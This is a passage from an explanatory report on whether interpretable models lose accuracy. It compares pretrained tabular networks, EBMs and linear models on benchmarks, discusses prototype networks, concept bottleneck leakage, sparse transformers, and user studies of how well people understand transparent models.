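In the same snapshot, a tuned and ensembled EBM has a rating of 1,254, about level with TabPFN v2. The row limit probably lowers version 2's rating, since 15 of the 51 datasets have more than 10,000 training rows. Even so, most of TabPFN's lead over the EBM on this leaderboard comes from versions released since late 2025, after nearly all the studies people cite on the accuracy gap.

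### Ratings on TabArena's small datasets

*TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports separate ratings for the 36 smallest TabArena datasets, which have 500 to 10,000 training rows. The TabPFN-3.5 model has a rating of 1,796 at its default settings, compared with 1,372 for tuned and ensembled LightGBM. With that 424-point lead, it should beat LightGBM on about 92% of such datasets. The best model trained from scratch is the neural network RealMLP, at 1,455. But TabSwift, another pretrained network, is rated only 1,350, so pretraining doesn't guarantee a good result.

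TabPFN-3.5 also leads LightGBM on the 15 larger datasets, by 721 points. The improvability figures imply that its error is about 10% lower than LightGBM's on both the small and the larger datasets, so it wins more consistently on the larger ones but by a similar margin. This is probably because chance decides more of the comparisons when the test sets are small.

Prior Labs' table for the small datasets doesn't include EBMs or linear models. The October snapshot is the closest substitute, since 36 of its 51 datasets are the small ones. TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo-Tabular, another pretrained network, run at their default settings. All the other models below are tuned and ensembled.

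| Model | Elo | Improvability, % | Chance of beating the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4 | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 7.6 | 97% |
| LightGBM | 1,410 | 17.1 | 71% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6 | – |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7 | 39% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8 | 18% |

The transparent models' ratings depend heavily on the type of outcome. When the outcome is a category, the EBM is rated 1,302, not far behind LightGBM at 1,416. When the outcome is a number, the EBM is rated 1,150, slightly below a random forest, and linear regression is rated only 435.

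Improvability gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the lender would lose by using an EBM. On the classification datasets, the figures imply that TabPFN-3.5's error is about 14% lower than the EBM's, and LightGBM's about 3% lower. If the lender's EBM had an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM would have about 0.903 and TabPFN-3.5 about 0.914. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, TabPFN-3.5 would rank about 14 more pairs correctly than the EBM. That gap is larger than the one between LightGBM and the EBM, but a lender with 200 loans still could not detect it on its own data.

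### How far to trust the ratings

Prior Labs, which develops and sells TabPFN, wrote the report that gives the figures for the small datasets. Two of the four maintainers of the TabArena leaderboard also have positions at Prior Labs, according to the disclosures in Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), *Beyond IID*. They therefore have a stake in the EBM's strongest rivals.

Developers also decide which competitors to include. *TabFM* (2026), which presents a pretrained network from Google, ranks it first on TabArena among models at default settings. The TabPFN-3.5 report ranks TabPFN-3.5 ahead of TabFM on the same 51 datasets. By the October snapshot, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 had passed both. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gave its own model, Seldon, a score of 1,904, below newer scores for Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2. The order at the top changes almost monthly, but pretrained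 networks hold the top places in every one of these reports.

Ratings from different leaderboard snapshots can't be compared. LightGBM had 1,532 points in the first version of TabArena and 1,410 in October 2026, and its lead over the EBM shrank from 240 points to 156 as new models were added. The scoring can also differ. The Seldon leaderboard uses AUC for every dataset, while TabArena uses another measure for datasets with more than two categories. An EBM rating from 2025 therefore can't be used for the missing entry in Prior Labs' table.

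*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark separate from TabArena, gives a similar result. It compares 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, and two versions of TabPFN-2.5 have the highest ratings after tuning. Single decision trees, even when tuned, and a linear model at its default settings rate below an untuned random forest. These transparent models are weak or untuned, so the result is better evidence of how well pretrained networks perform on biomedical data than of how large the gap to an EBM is.

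Pretrained networks are also quick to use. With a graphics processor, TabPFN-3.5 takes about two seconds per 1,000 training rows, compared with about seven minutes to tune and ensemble LightGBM. That removes one of the usual reasons for a small clinic to choose a less accurate model. The licence is a bigger obstacle for the lender, because the published weights are free for research and testing, but using the outputs in commercial decisions requires a paid agreement.

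### Very small tables, new branches and later years

Purucker and colleagues built BeyondArena to cover data that TabArena leaves out, including tables with fewer than 500 training rows and data where a random split would be misleading. They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, of which 52 have between 100 and 1,000 training rows. For 21 datasets, they train on earlier cases and test on later ones, as when a lender applies a model to next year's applicants. For another 18, they test on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or a lender's new branch.

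How the data is split can change the result completely. When Purucker and colleagues split the rows of the grouped dataset "musk" at random, nearly every model had an error of zero, because rows from the same group appeared on both sides of the split. The task became hard once they kept each group on one side.

The benchmark's main comparison includes three pretrained networks, among them TabPFN-2.6, and eight models trained from scratch. On the 52 smallest datasets, the pretrained TabICLv2 has the best average rank. Relative to the other models, the pretrained networks did about as well with a few hundred rows as with 50,000. Very small tables are therefore not a weak point for them, at least down to the benchmark's minimum of 100 rows.

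Linear and logistic regression are the only transparent models in BeyondArena, which has no EBM, decision tree or rule list. Across all 142 datasets, tuned and ensembled linear models rate 889 and TabPFN-2.6 rates 1,224, on a scale where untuned XGBoost rates 1,000. Linear models had the best score on about 6 datasets. On one dataset for predicting which customers will leave, logistic regression had an AUC of about 0.83 and CatBoost 0.92.

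Linear models compare better with older black boxes than with pretrained ones. In Cheng and colleagues' October results for BeyondArena, which use the same scale, linear models rate 949 on datasets with categorical outcomes, almost level with tuned and ensembled random forests at 962. The pretrained network TabPFN-3.5 is far ahead of both, at 1,377. Comparing logistic regression only with a random forest on these datasets would miss that much larger gap. On numerical outcomes, linear models drop to 793 and forests to 924.

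Purucker and colleagues then looked at when pretrained networks fall behind. They ranked 28 versions of the models on each dataset and used a regression to separate the effects of overlapping properties. The best pretrained network ranked about 8 places lower when there were more than 100,000 training rows, and about 6 places lower when it was tested on new groups. Testing on later cases had no clear effect of its own. The networks had seemed weak on datasets tested that way because 57% of them are also very large. The lender with 200 loans is far below that size, but its model might do worse at a new branch, which would be a new group.

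Pretrained networks have trouble with grouped data partly because the benchmark usually removes the column that identifies the group. A model trained from scratch can still adapt, because the tuning procedure tests each setting on groups that the model has not seen. A pretrained network has no tuning step and no information about which rows belong together. Prior Labs put the column back for the datasets where each row has its own outcome. On grouped datasets with up to 100,000 rows, that moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first. But the company found the best treatment by trying several on the benchmark itself, which biases the result upward. There are also only 18 grouped datasets, and Purucker and colleagues found a reliable difference between models in just 5% of the pairs they compared on them.

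A GAM might stay fairly accurate on a new branch. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM in regions missing from the training data. BeyondArena doesn't show whether the additive model would also lose less than a pretrained network.

Another result in *Beyond IID* suggests some caution about TabArena. The three pretrained networks led on 49 of TabArena's own datasets, but on 20 new datasets that meet similar criteria, they all did much worse and RealMLP beat them. Purucker and colleagues point out that many of the new tables are larger and wider, or have columns with very many categories. Developers may also have been using TabArena scores to guide their designs. The later TabPFN-3.5 leads on BeyondArena's tables of up to 100,000 rows in its developer's tests, so newer networks seem to have closed much of this gap.

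### A prediction as a weighted list of past loans

Supporters of transparency have begun to adapt these networks instead of competing with them. KernelICL (2026) makes every prediction a weighted average of the training labels:

p = Σ wₙ yₙ

Here yₙ is 1 if past loan n defaulted and 0 if it was repaid, and the weights wₙ add up to 1. Suppose two defaulted loans have weights of 0.30 and 0.20, and one repaid loan has a weight of 0.10. The other 197 loans share the remaining 0.40, of which 0.08 belongs to loans that defaulted. The predicted chance of default is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.08, or 58%. The lender can read the files for the three loans with the largest weights and judge whether they resemble the application.

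KernelICL scores 82.88%, within 0.2% of TabICL, so the restriction lowers the score very little. One reason may be that the networks already work in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues which found that tabular foundation models with different designs all make their final predictions using a simple form of similarity. TabPFN-3 uses an explicit version of the formula to classify a case. It compares the case with every training row, turns the similarities into weights and uses them to average the labels.

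The lender still can't see where the weights come from. Before TabPFN-3 compares any rows, it converts each one into a long list of numbers that also depend on the other rows in the table, so changing one past loan can shift the weights of all the others. The lender can see that a certain loan had a weight of 0.30, but not why the network treated it as similar, or whether debt or missed payments mattered more. The list of loans can also be too long to be useful, even though the average is exact, as when 200 loans have a weight of 0.005 each.

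Ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction, which Billa and colleagues class as algorithmically transparent, uses a distance measure that a person can write down. KernelICL replaces that measure with a neural network, which makes it a gray box in which only the last step can be inspected. That may satisfy a doctor who wants to see similar patients, but it would be little help to a rejected applicant who asks what to change.

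### Choosing a GAM's interactions with a pretrained network

In 2026, other researchers proposed using a foundation model to choose the interactions for a GAM. An EBM chooses its pairs of features from the errors that remain after it fits a curve to each feature. With 200 loans, those errors are mostly noise, so some pairs will look important by chance. A pretrained network's predictions should be more reliable for choosing pairs, because they also draw on patterns in millions of other tables.

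One way to measure an interaction is to ask the network about four versions of the same applicant and convert the answers to scores:

| | One year in job | Eight years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of $30,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Debt of $10,000 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

A short time in the job adds 0.7 to the score when debt is high and 0.4 when debt is low. These numbers would be equal if the two inputs acted separately, so the 0.3 difference measures their interaction. A program can repeat this for many applicants and every pair of inputs, keep the few pairs with the largest average differences, and fit a GAM with those terms to the real outcomes.

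The lender can read every curve and heatmap in the finished GAM, which makes its decisions without the network. But nobody can fully check why the network selected one pair of features over another, and if it misses an important pair, the GAM will lack that term without any sign of the omission. This is a milder risk than a hidden step in each prediction, because a bad term at least appears on a plot, where a loan officer can question it.

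The approach probably can't close the whole gap, because the GAM still has to learn the shape of each curve from 200 loans and can't express patterns that depend on many inputs together. When CALM used XGBoost for a similar purpose, CALM closed about a third of the gap between XGBoost and an EBM without pairs. A lender could go further and train the GAM on the network's predictions for thousands of made-up applicants, as Trepan did with decision trees, but the GAM would then copy the network's mistakes too.

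## Images, text and other raw data

Each column in a loan table, such as the number of missed payments, has the same meaning in every row, so a curve for that column is informative. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a row of 150,528 numbers, none of which means anything alone. If the camera moves slightly while photographing a bird, nearly all the numbers change, even though the picture still shows the same bird. An EBM with one curve for each of these numbers would be transparent, but it would predict badly and nobody could learn anything from its curves.

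Single words are a little more informative than single pixels, since "awful" usually signals something bad. But "good" means the opposite in "not good", and a model that uses phrases to capture this soon has too many of them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases.

A readable model of raw data therefore needs readable features between the input and the prediction, such as "red wing" for a photograph or "bone spur" for an x-ray. In practice a neural network has to extract these features, and that network is opaque, which is one reason to think the gap between interpretable and black-box models can't be closed on raw data. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the perceived trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to early image models built on named features. Neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon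 overtook them.

Rudin disagreed in 2018, when she included computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes. She now accepts that complex neural networks dominate in image and language tasks. The two positions are compatible if designers can build neural networks whose decision step people can understand, which her group tried to do with photographs of birds.

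### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. The main test was CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The network works in three steps:

1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one region.
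2. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same length. For each prototype it finds the closest cell, at distance d, and computes a similarity of log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. With ε at 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7.
3. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each species. The highest total wins.

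In one example, a bird's head scored 6.5 for similarity to the head of a red-bellied woodpecker from the training set, and its wing scored 4.4 for similarity to a woodpecker's wing. A person can compare the pictures in each pair and add up the scores again.

Training makes those pictures possible. The program first adjusts the network so that each photograph has a region close to a prototype of its own species and none close to a prototype of another species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a real training photograph of the same species. Finally, it refits the weights with a penalty that discourages reasoning by elimination, such as "species A, because it does not resemble species B".

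Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six image networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Underlying network | With prototypes, % correct | Without, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

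Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it for the two weakest networks. The best network with prototypes was 2.1 points less accurate than the best without. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong black box, but three black boxes could be combined too. On uncropped photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8% and B-CNN reached 84.1%.

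The original scores may also be slightly too high, since *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that ProtoPNet's code let accuracy on the test set influence training. However, in *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and Guo (2024) improved the design by tuning it more thoroughly and using a similarity measure based on angles. Their version reached 86.2% on uncropped photographs with only 253 prototypes. That is higher than B-CNN's score, though B-CNN was an old model by then.

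A prototype network can outperform a standard one when its design fits the task. In *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026), a prototype network scored 97.8% and a standard network scored 93.7%. The task was artificial and its labelling rule matched the way the prototypes worked, so the result is weak evidence of how such networks perform on real photographs.

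### What a prototype stands for

The picture beside a prototype may mislead viewers, because ProtoPNet measures similarity between lists of numbers inside an opaque network, and two regions can be close there without looking alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially crafted noise or traces of JPEG compression could lead ProtoPNet to incoherent matches. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), which describes a later version, reports that some parts the model treats as similar do not match in meaning.

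A prototype can also represent several things at once. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes one that matched both heads and wings. The paper compares networks by "purity", a measure of how consistently a prototype picks out the same part of the bird. ProtoPNet scores 0.44 out of 1. ProtoPool, a more accurate successor (85.5% accuracy), scores 0.35, and ProtoTree (82.2% accuracy) scores 0.13.

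Those figures suggest that designers gained accuracy by accepting muddled prototypes, but other evidence suggests that accuracy and clear prototypes need not conflict. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) used two different measures, consistency and stability, and found that more accurate prototype networks tended to do better on both. In the 2025 work, splitting ten muddled prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy. When Willard and colleagues tuned for accuracy and prototype quality together, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.5 to +1.3 points.

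ProtoPNet is only partly interpretable, because the first step of the network remains opaque even with better prototypes. A reader can check that the model matched one wing to another, but can't tell which property of the wing produced the score.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from an image, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. One version graded the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The other identified the birds in CUB from 112 attributes, such as wing color. People had to label the concepts in the training images, but the finished model needs only the image.

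There are three ways to train a concept bottleneck model. An *independent* bottleneck learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and a *sequential* one learns to predict it from the predicted concepts. A *joint* bottleneck learns to predict the concepts and the label at the same time, so its predicted concepts can move away from the true ones if that improves label prediction.

| Model | Knee x-rays, RMSE | Birds, % wrong |
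|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard black box | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Black box that also learned the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |

The last row gives the fairest comparison, because that black box was trained with the same concept labels. The best bottleneck model was 3.7 points worse than that black box on the bird images and slightly better on the knee images, though by less than the variation between training runs.

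The knee model was less readable than its ten concepts made it seem, because its second step was a small neural network. A linear second step was about as accurate, but a radiologist's corrections would help more with the network. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts with the true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An expert can't correct a standard black box in this way, because it doesn't predict concepts as a separate step.

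### Fewer images, more labels

Using concepts can also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. On the knee x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did roughly as well as the standard black box trained on all of it. There was no such reduction on the birds, although the joint bottleneck did slightly better than the black box when data were scarce.

For the knee result, each x-ray needs eleven labels (ten concepts and a grade) instead of one, so a quarter of the images takes 2.75 times as many labels as the full set with grades alone. A hospital might gladly accept that, because asking a radiologist for more detail on an existing image is often cheaper than finding another patient. Even a quarter of this dataset is thousands of x-rays.

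Koh and colleagues worked out when to expect a saving in a simplified case where every relationship is linear. With d inputs, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a direct model, is at most:

(σ_Y² × k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is 0.1, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to about a half. The result holds as the number of examples becomes very large, so it is only a rough guide for small samples.

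Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, removed the need for human labels. Their method, LaBo, uses the language model GPT-3 to describe each class and CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, to score how well each description fits an image. A linear model turns the scores into a prediction. They compared LaBo with a black-box model, a linear model fitted directly to CLIP's uninterpretable output. The figures are average accuracies across 11 datasets.

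| Training images per class | LaBo, % correct | Black box, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 68.1 | 65.1 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| 8 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| All available | 85.7 | 87.4 |

As with small tables, the interpretable model loses its lead as the data grows, here at about four images per class. LaBo's early lead probably came from GPT-3's knowledge of what each class looks like, rather than from being interpretable. The rival model had to learn what each class looks like from one or two pictures.

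### Accuracy the concepts cannot explain

Many later concept bottleneck models follow LaBo in scoring concepts automatically, and the accuracy of some depends little on what the concepts mean. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with vocabulary from Roman law. Accuracy on a dataset with 100 kinds of object stayed above 85%.

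Simple algebra explains it. If h is the image network's output, W_c the grid of weights that turns it into concept scores and W_f the grid that turns those into labels, then:

W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h

Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one linear step. With enough concepts, training can choose W_f so that the product equals whatever grid works best, and the concepts between the two steps make no difference.

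Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear function inside the concept step, and using meaningless concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The model still got roughly 60% correct on a task where guessing gets 1%, so even the repaired model gets a lot of information through meaningless concepts. With sensible concepts and some training on the black box's outputs, it reached 85.5%, against 91.3% for a linear model on the same image network. With the best image network and concept scorer, the gap narrowed to 96.1% against 96.6%. Both models share the opaque image network, so the half-point difference is the accuracy lost by making only the last stage readable.

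Researchers call this problem leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes it as information in a predicted concept value beyond the probability that the concept is present. For example, a score of 0.83 for "red wing" might go with one species and 0.81 with another. Rounding every score to yes or no reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested how accurately a model could identify birds from concepts alone. They gave three kinds of classifier the attributes that a person had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while published concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. Leakage explains only part of the difference, because a single online worker labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and an image can show differences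 of degree that a yes-or-no label cannot record.

Much of the rest seems to come from Koh and colleagues' decision to clean up those labels by majority vote. Every photograph of a species then has the same 112 labels, even if the bird's tail is out of sight, so the list identifies the species. A network that recognises the species by any means can get all 112 concepts right without detecting any of them. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail.

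They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In one popular design, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Reading the concept scores would have revealed almost nothing about why the prediction changed.

Bottlenecks suit the knee x-rays better than the bird images. Radiologists labelled each x-ray separately, and they use the same concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of what the model needs. The 112 bird attributes leave out many of the differences between species.

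Defenders of leakage have these incomplete concept lists in mind. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates information about the label from information about other concepts, and Saralajew and colleagues accept that an accurate model may need some leakage when concepts are missing. That is a reasonable defence of the model's accuracy, but a reader still needs to know how much of a prediction comes from the named concepts.

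Others have tried to stop the leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels among the training images. A faithful model should then do no better than chance. The paper's own model passed, but a well-known bottleneck model with automatic concepts leaked strongly.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) takes its concepts from the network. It starts with a large pool of patterns from a sparse autoencoder, which XNNTab also uses for tables. A program repeatedly adds the pattern that best explains the remaining differences between the small model's predictions and a black box's, and names the patterns at the end. On six image and two text datasets, the resulting model stayed close to the black box with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. A person can check a few dozen names, but a name may fit a pattern only loosely, and the network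 that computes the patterns remains opaque.

### Readable scores for phrases

For text, Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, used a language model to build a transparent one and then set it aside. Their additive model, Aug-GAM, splits a text into short phrases and passes each phrase separately through BERT, an early language network, which returns a list of numbers φ. Training learns one list of weights, w, for all phrases:

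score of a text = β₀ + Σ w·φ(phrase)

Each phrase contributes a fixed score, w·φ, so the program can store the scores in a dictionary and discard BERT. To classify a film review, it looks up the phrases and adds their scores. The model can also score phrases that never appeared in training, which is valuable when data are scarce. In the smallest dataset, 91% of three-word phrases occurred only once.

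| Dataset (training texts) | Phrase counts, % correct | Aug-GAM, % correct | Fine-tuned BERT, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news (2,313) | 85.0 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes (8,530) | 75.0 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Emotion in tweets (16,000) | 89.0 | 89.5 | 93.6 |
| Film reviews, SST2 (67,349) | 82.8 | 86.9 | 92.4 |

Aug-GAM closed more than half the gap on the two smallest datasets and 11% of it on the tweets. It remained 4 to 6 points behind BERT, which is far weaker than current language models.

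Their second model, Aug-Tree, is a decision tree that checks for phrases. When the tree splits on a word such as "fell", GPT-3 suggests similar words, and the program keeps those that do not make the split worse, such as "slipped" and "plunged". Aug-Tree was less accurate than Aug-GAM, but its branches are easier to understand than Aug-GAM's dictionary, which may hold 100,000 phrases.

With either model, a person can follow the final step exactly, but not the features that go into it. A reader can see that "not very" lowers a review's score, but the size of the reduction comes from BERT's numbers, which nobody can interpret. The phrase scores seem sensible, since their rank correlation with human ratings of the phrases was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for a model that only counted phrases.

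Reported results for bottleneck models are stronger on text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same accuracy as a black-box counterpart on text classification. As with images, an uninterpretable network computes how strongly each concept applies.

### Language models with most weights at zero

All the models above choose from a fixed set of answers. A model that writes text or code has no short list of concepts to base its output on. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore tried to make the network's internal calculation readable. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on Python code.

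After every training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each grid to zero. It starts with a full network and gradually keeps fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

To find out how a model performs a task, the researchers remove as many units as possible while the model still does the task well, fixing each removed unit at its average value. The remaining units and their connections form a circuit. Across 20 simple coding tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with 12 units and nine connections, determines whether a piece of text should close with a single or double quotation mark. One unit detects an opening mark, another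 records its type, and a later step copies the type to the end.

Circuits of this kind can reveal a model's faults in advance. One counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, and very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

A sparse model, in which most weights are zero, needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of equal ability. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because training can choose among more connections to keep. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed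 about a day to interpret each of three circuits, which were chosen because they looked simple.

Later work has made the small models easier to read but has not removed that limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have meanings that a person can state, far more than in ordinary networks. In November, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

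The strongest general models of 2026 remain black boxes, and no transparent model comes close to them. Gao and colleagues call it "infeasible" to train an interpretable frontier model with their method. They instead suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer, to study a narrow behavior such as deception. In an early trial on small models, changing the "quote type" signal in the sparse model made the ordinary one much more likely to output the other quotation mark.

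## Whether people understand transparent models better

Most studies of the trade-off between accuracy and transparency measure only accuracy. They call a model transparent if it belongs to a certain family or meets a size limit, such as seven parts. Billa and colleagues explain that they ranked their sixteen methods by accuracy because nobody can objectively compare the interpretability of a tree, a formula and an EBM. But if loan officers understand an EBM no better than a random forest, a lender that gives up accuracy to use the EBM may gain little.

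### Three kinds of transparency

The terms "simulatable", "decomposable" and "algorithmically transparent" follow the definitions in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Simulatability concerns the whole model, decomposability concerns its separate parts, and algorithmic transparency concerns how it is trained, for example whether anyone can prove that training will reach a single solution on new data.

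A model can do well by one of these definitions and badly by another, as three examples show:

| Model | Can a person run it? | Does each part make sense? | Do we understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 12 levels and 4,096 leaves | One prediction takes 12 questions, but nobody can take in the whole tree | Yes, each split is a plain condition | Each step is simple, but the result may not be the best tree |
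| Linear model with 300 inputs | No, each prediction takes up to 300 multiplications | Yes, if the inputs are meaningful | Yes, it has a single best solution unless some inputs are redundant |
| EBM with 40 curves and 20 heatmaps | Only with patience, since each prediction takes 60 lookups | Mostly, but one input's effect may be spread over several plots | Partly, since the result depends on random samples and on when training stops |

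Even a weight that seems clear can mislead. Lipton points out that a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its inputs include old age. Older people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so vaccination can look harmful in a model that omits age. He concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very long rule list.

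People also need to understand a model's inputs. Rossberg and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each column in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers. The researchers then took the ten most useful columns from each dataset and kept the five that the volunteers understood best. Accuracy stayed high, but the researchers have not yet tested whether people find the resulting explanations clearer.

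### Asking people to rate models

Charts like DARPA's place model types along a smooth curve, from accurate but opaque to readable but less accurate. In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) compared this curve with users' opinions of five common algorithms on four datasets. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) ran two more experiments for a longer article with the same title. They combined the published charts into one order, from most to least explainable: linear regression, decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles such as random forests, and deep neural networks.

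Both articles report that the trade-off in users' ratings is "much less gradual" than in the charts, and Herm's dissertation describes three groups of models instead of a steady decline. The trade-off also varied with the complexity of the data. In the second experiment, Herm and colleagues added explanations to their most accurate model. The explanations could make the model seem more explainable, but the effect depended heavily on their type.

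If models do fall into groups, a lender could switch to a more accurate model within the same group without making its system seem less clear. But these ratings measure how good an explanation seems, and a person can feel sure they understand a decision tree while misreading it.

### Predicting a model's answer

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested understanding more directly, with 168 people who work in education and 168 who work in property rental. The education group saw models that predict whether a Portuguese student will fail, and the rental group saw models that predict whether a house near Seattle will sell for at least $645,000.

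Each participant used one interpretable model, either a linear regression shown with its formula or a decision tree shown with its diagram. They also used a random forest, with or without SHAP explanations. For each model, they guessed its output for one student or house, named the input that mattered most to the model overall, and rated how well they understood it.

People did about equally well with both kinds of model, with no statistically significant difference on either task. They rated the interpretable models as more confusing in both studies, and in the housing study they also felt they understood the interpretable models less. These differences in ratings were significant, although the paper's discussion reports no difference on any of the four measures.

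The decision tree was a particular problem because many people assumed that the most important input must be at the top or bottom of the diagram. In the housing study, no input received more than 30 of the 76 answers about the tree, so at most 39% of people were right. With the linear regression, 71 of 84 people chose the same input.

Bell and colleagues told every participant how important each input was to the model, even for the forest without SHAP, so these results do not show that people understand a black box without any explanation. Participants could answer the question about the most important input from that information alone, so the experiment mainly tested whether a formula or diagram helps people who already know how important each input is. The question was also confusing, because it was about the model as a whole but came with a particular student or house. Each person guessed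 only one output per model, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Bell and colleagues also suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate models and the easiest to explain. In each study, the best black box was only one percentage point more accurate overall than the best interpretable model. The gap was larger among the quarter of houses that each model ranked as most likely to be expensive. XGBoost classified 85% of those houses correctly, and the decision tree 78%. But the participants saw the random forest instead of XGBoost, and it scored 78%, the same as the tree.

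### Catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) controlled the comparison more tightly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, they asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. In the main experiments, the model used either two or eight inputs, and people either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

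In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. This is the clearest evidence that a small transparent model is easier to understand. But these people followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model with hidden weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than its users.

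The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom and does not account for the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its estimate. People who could see the model's weights corrected its estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

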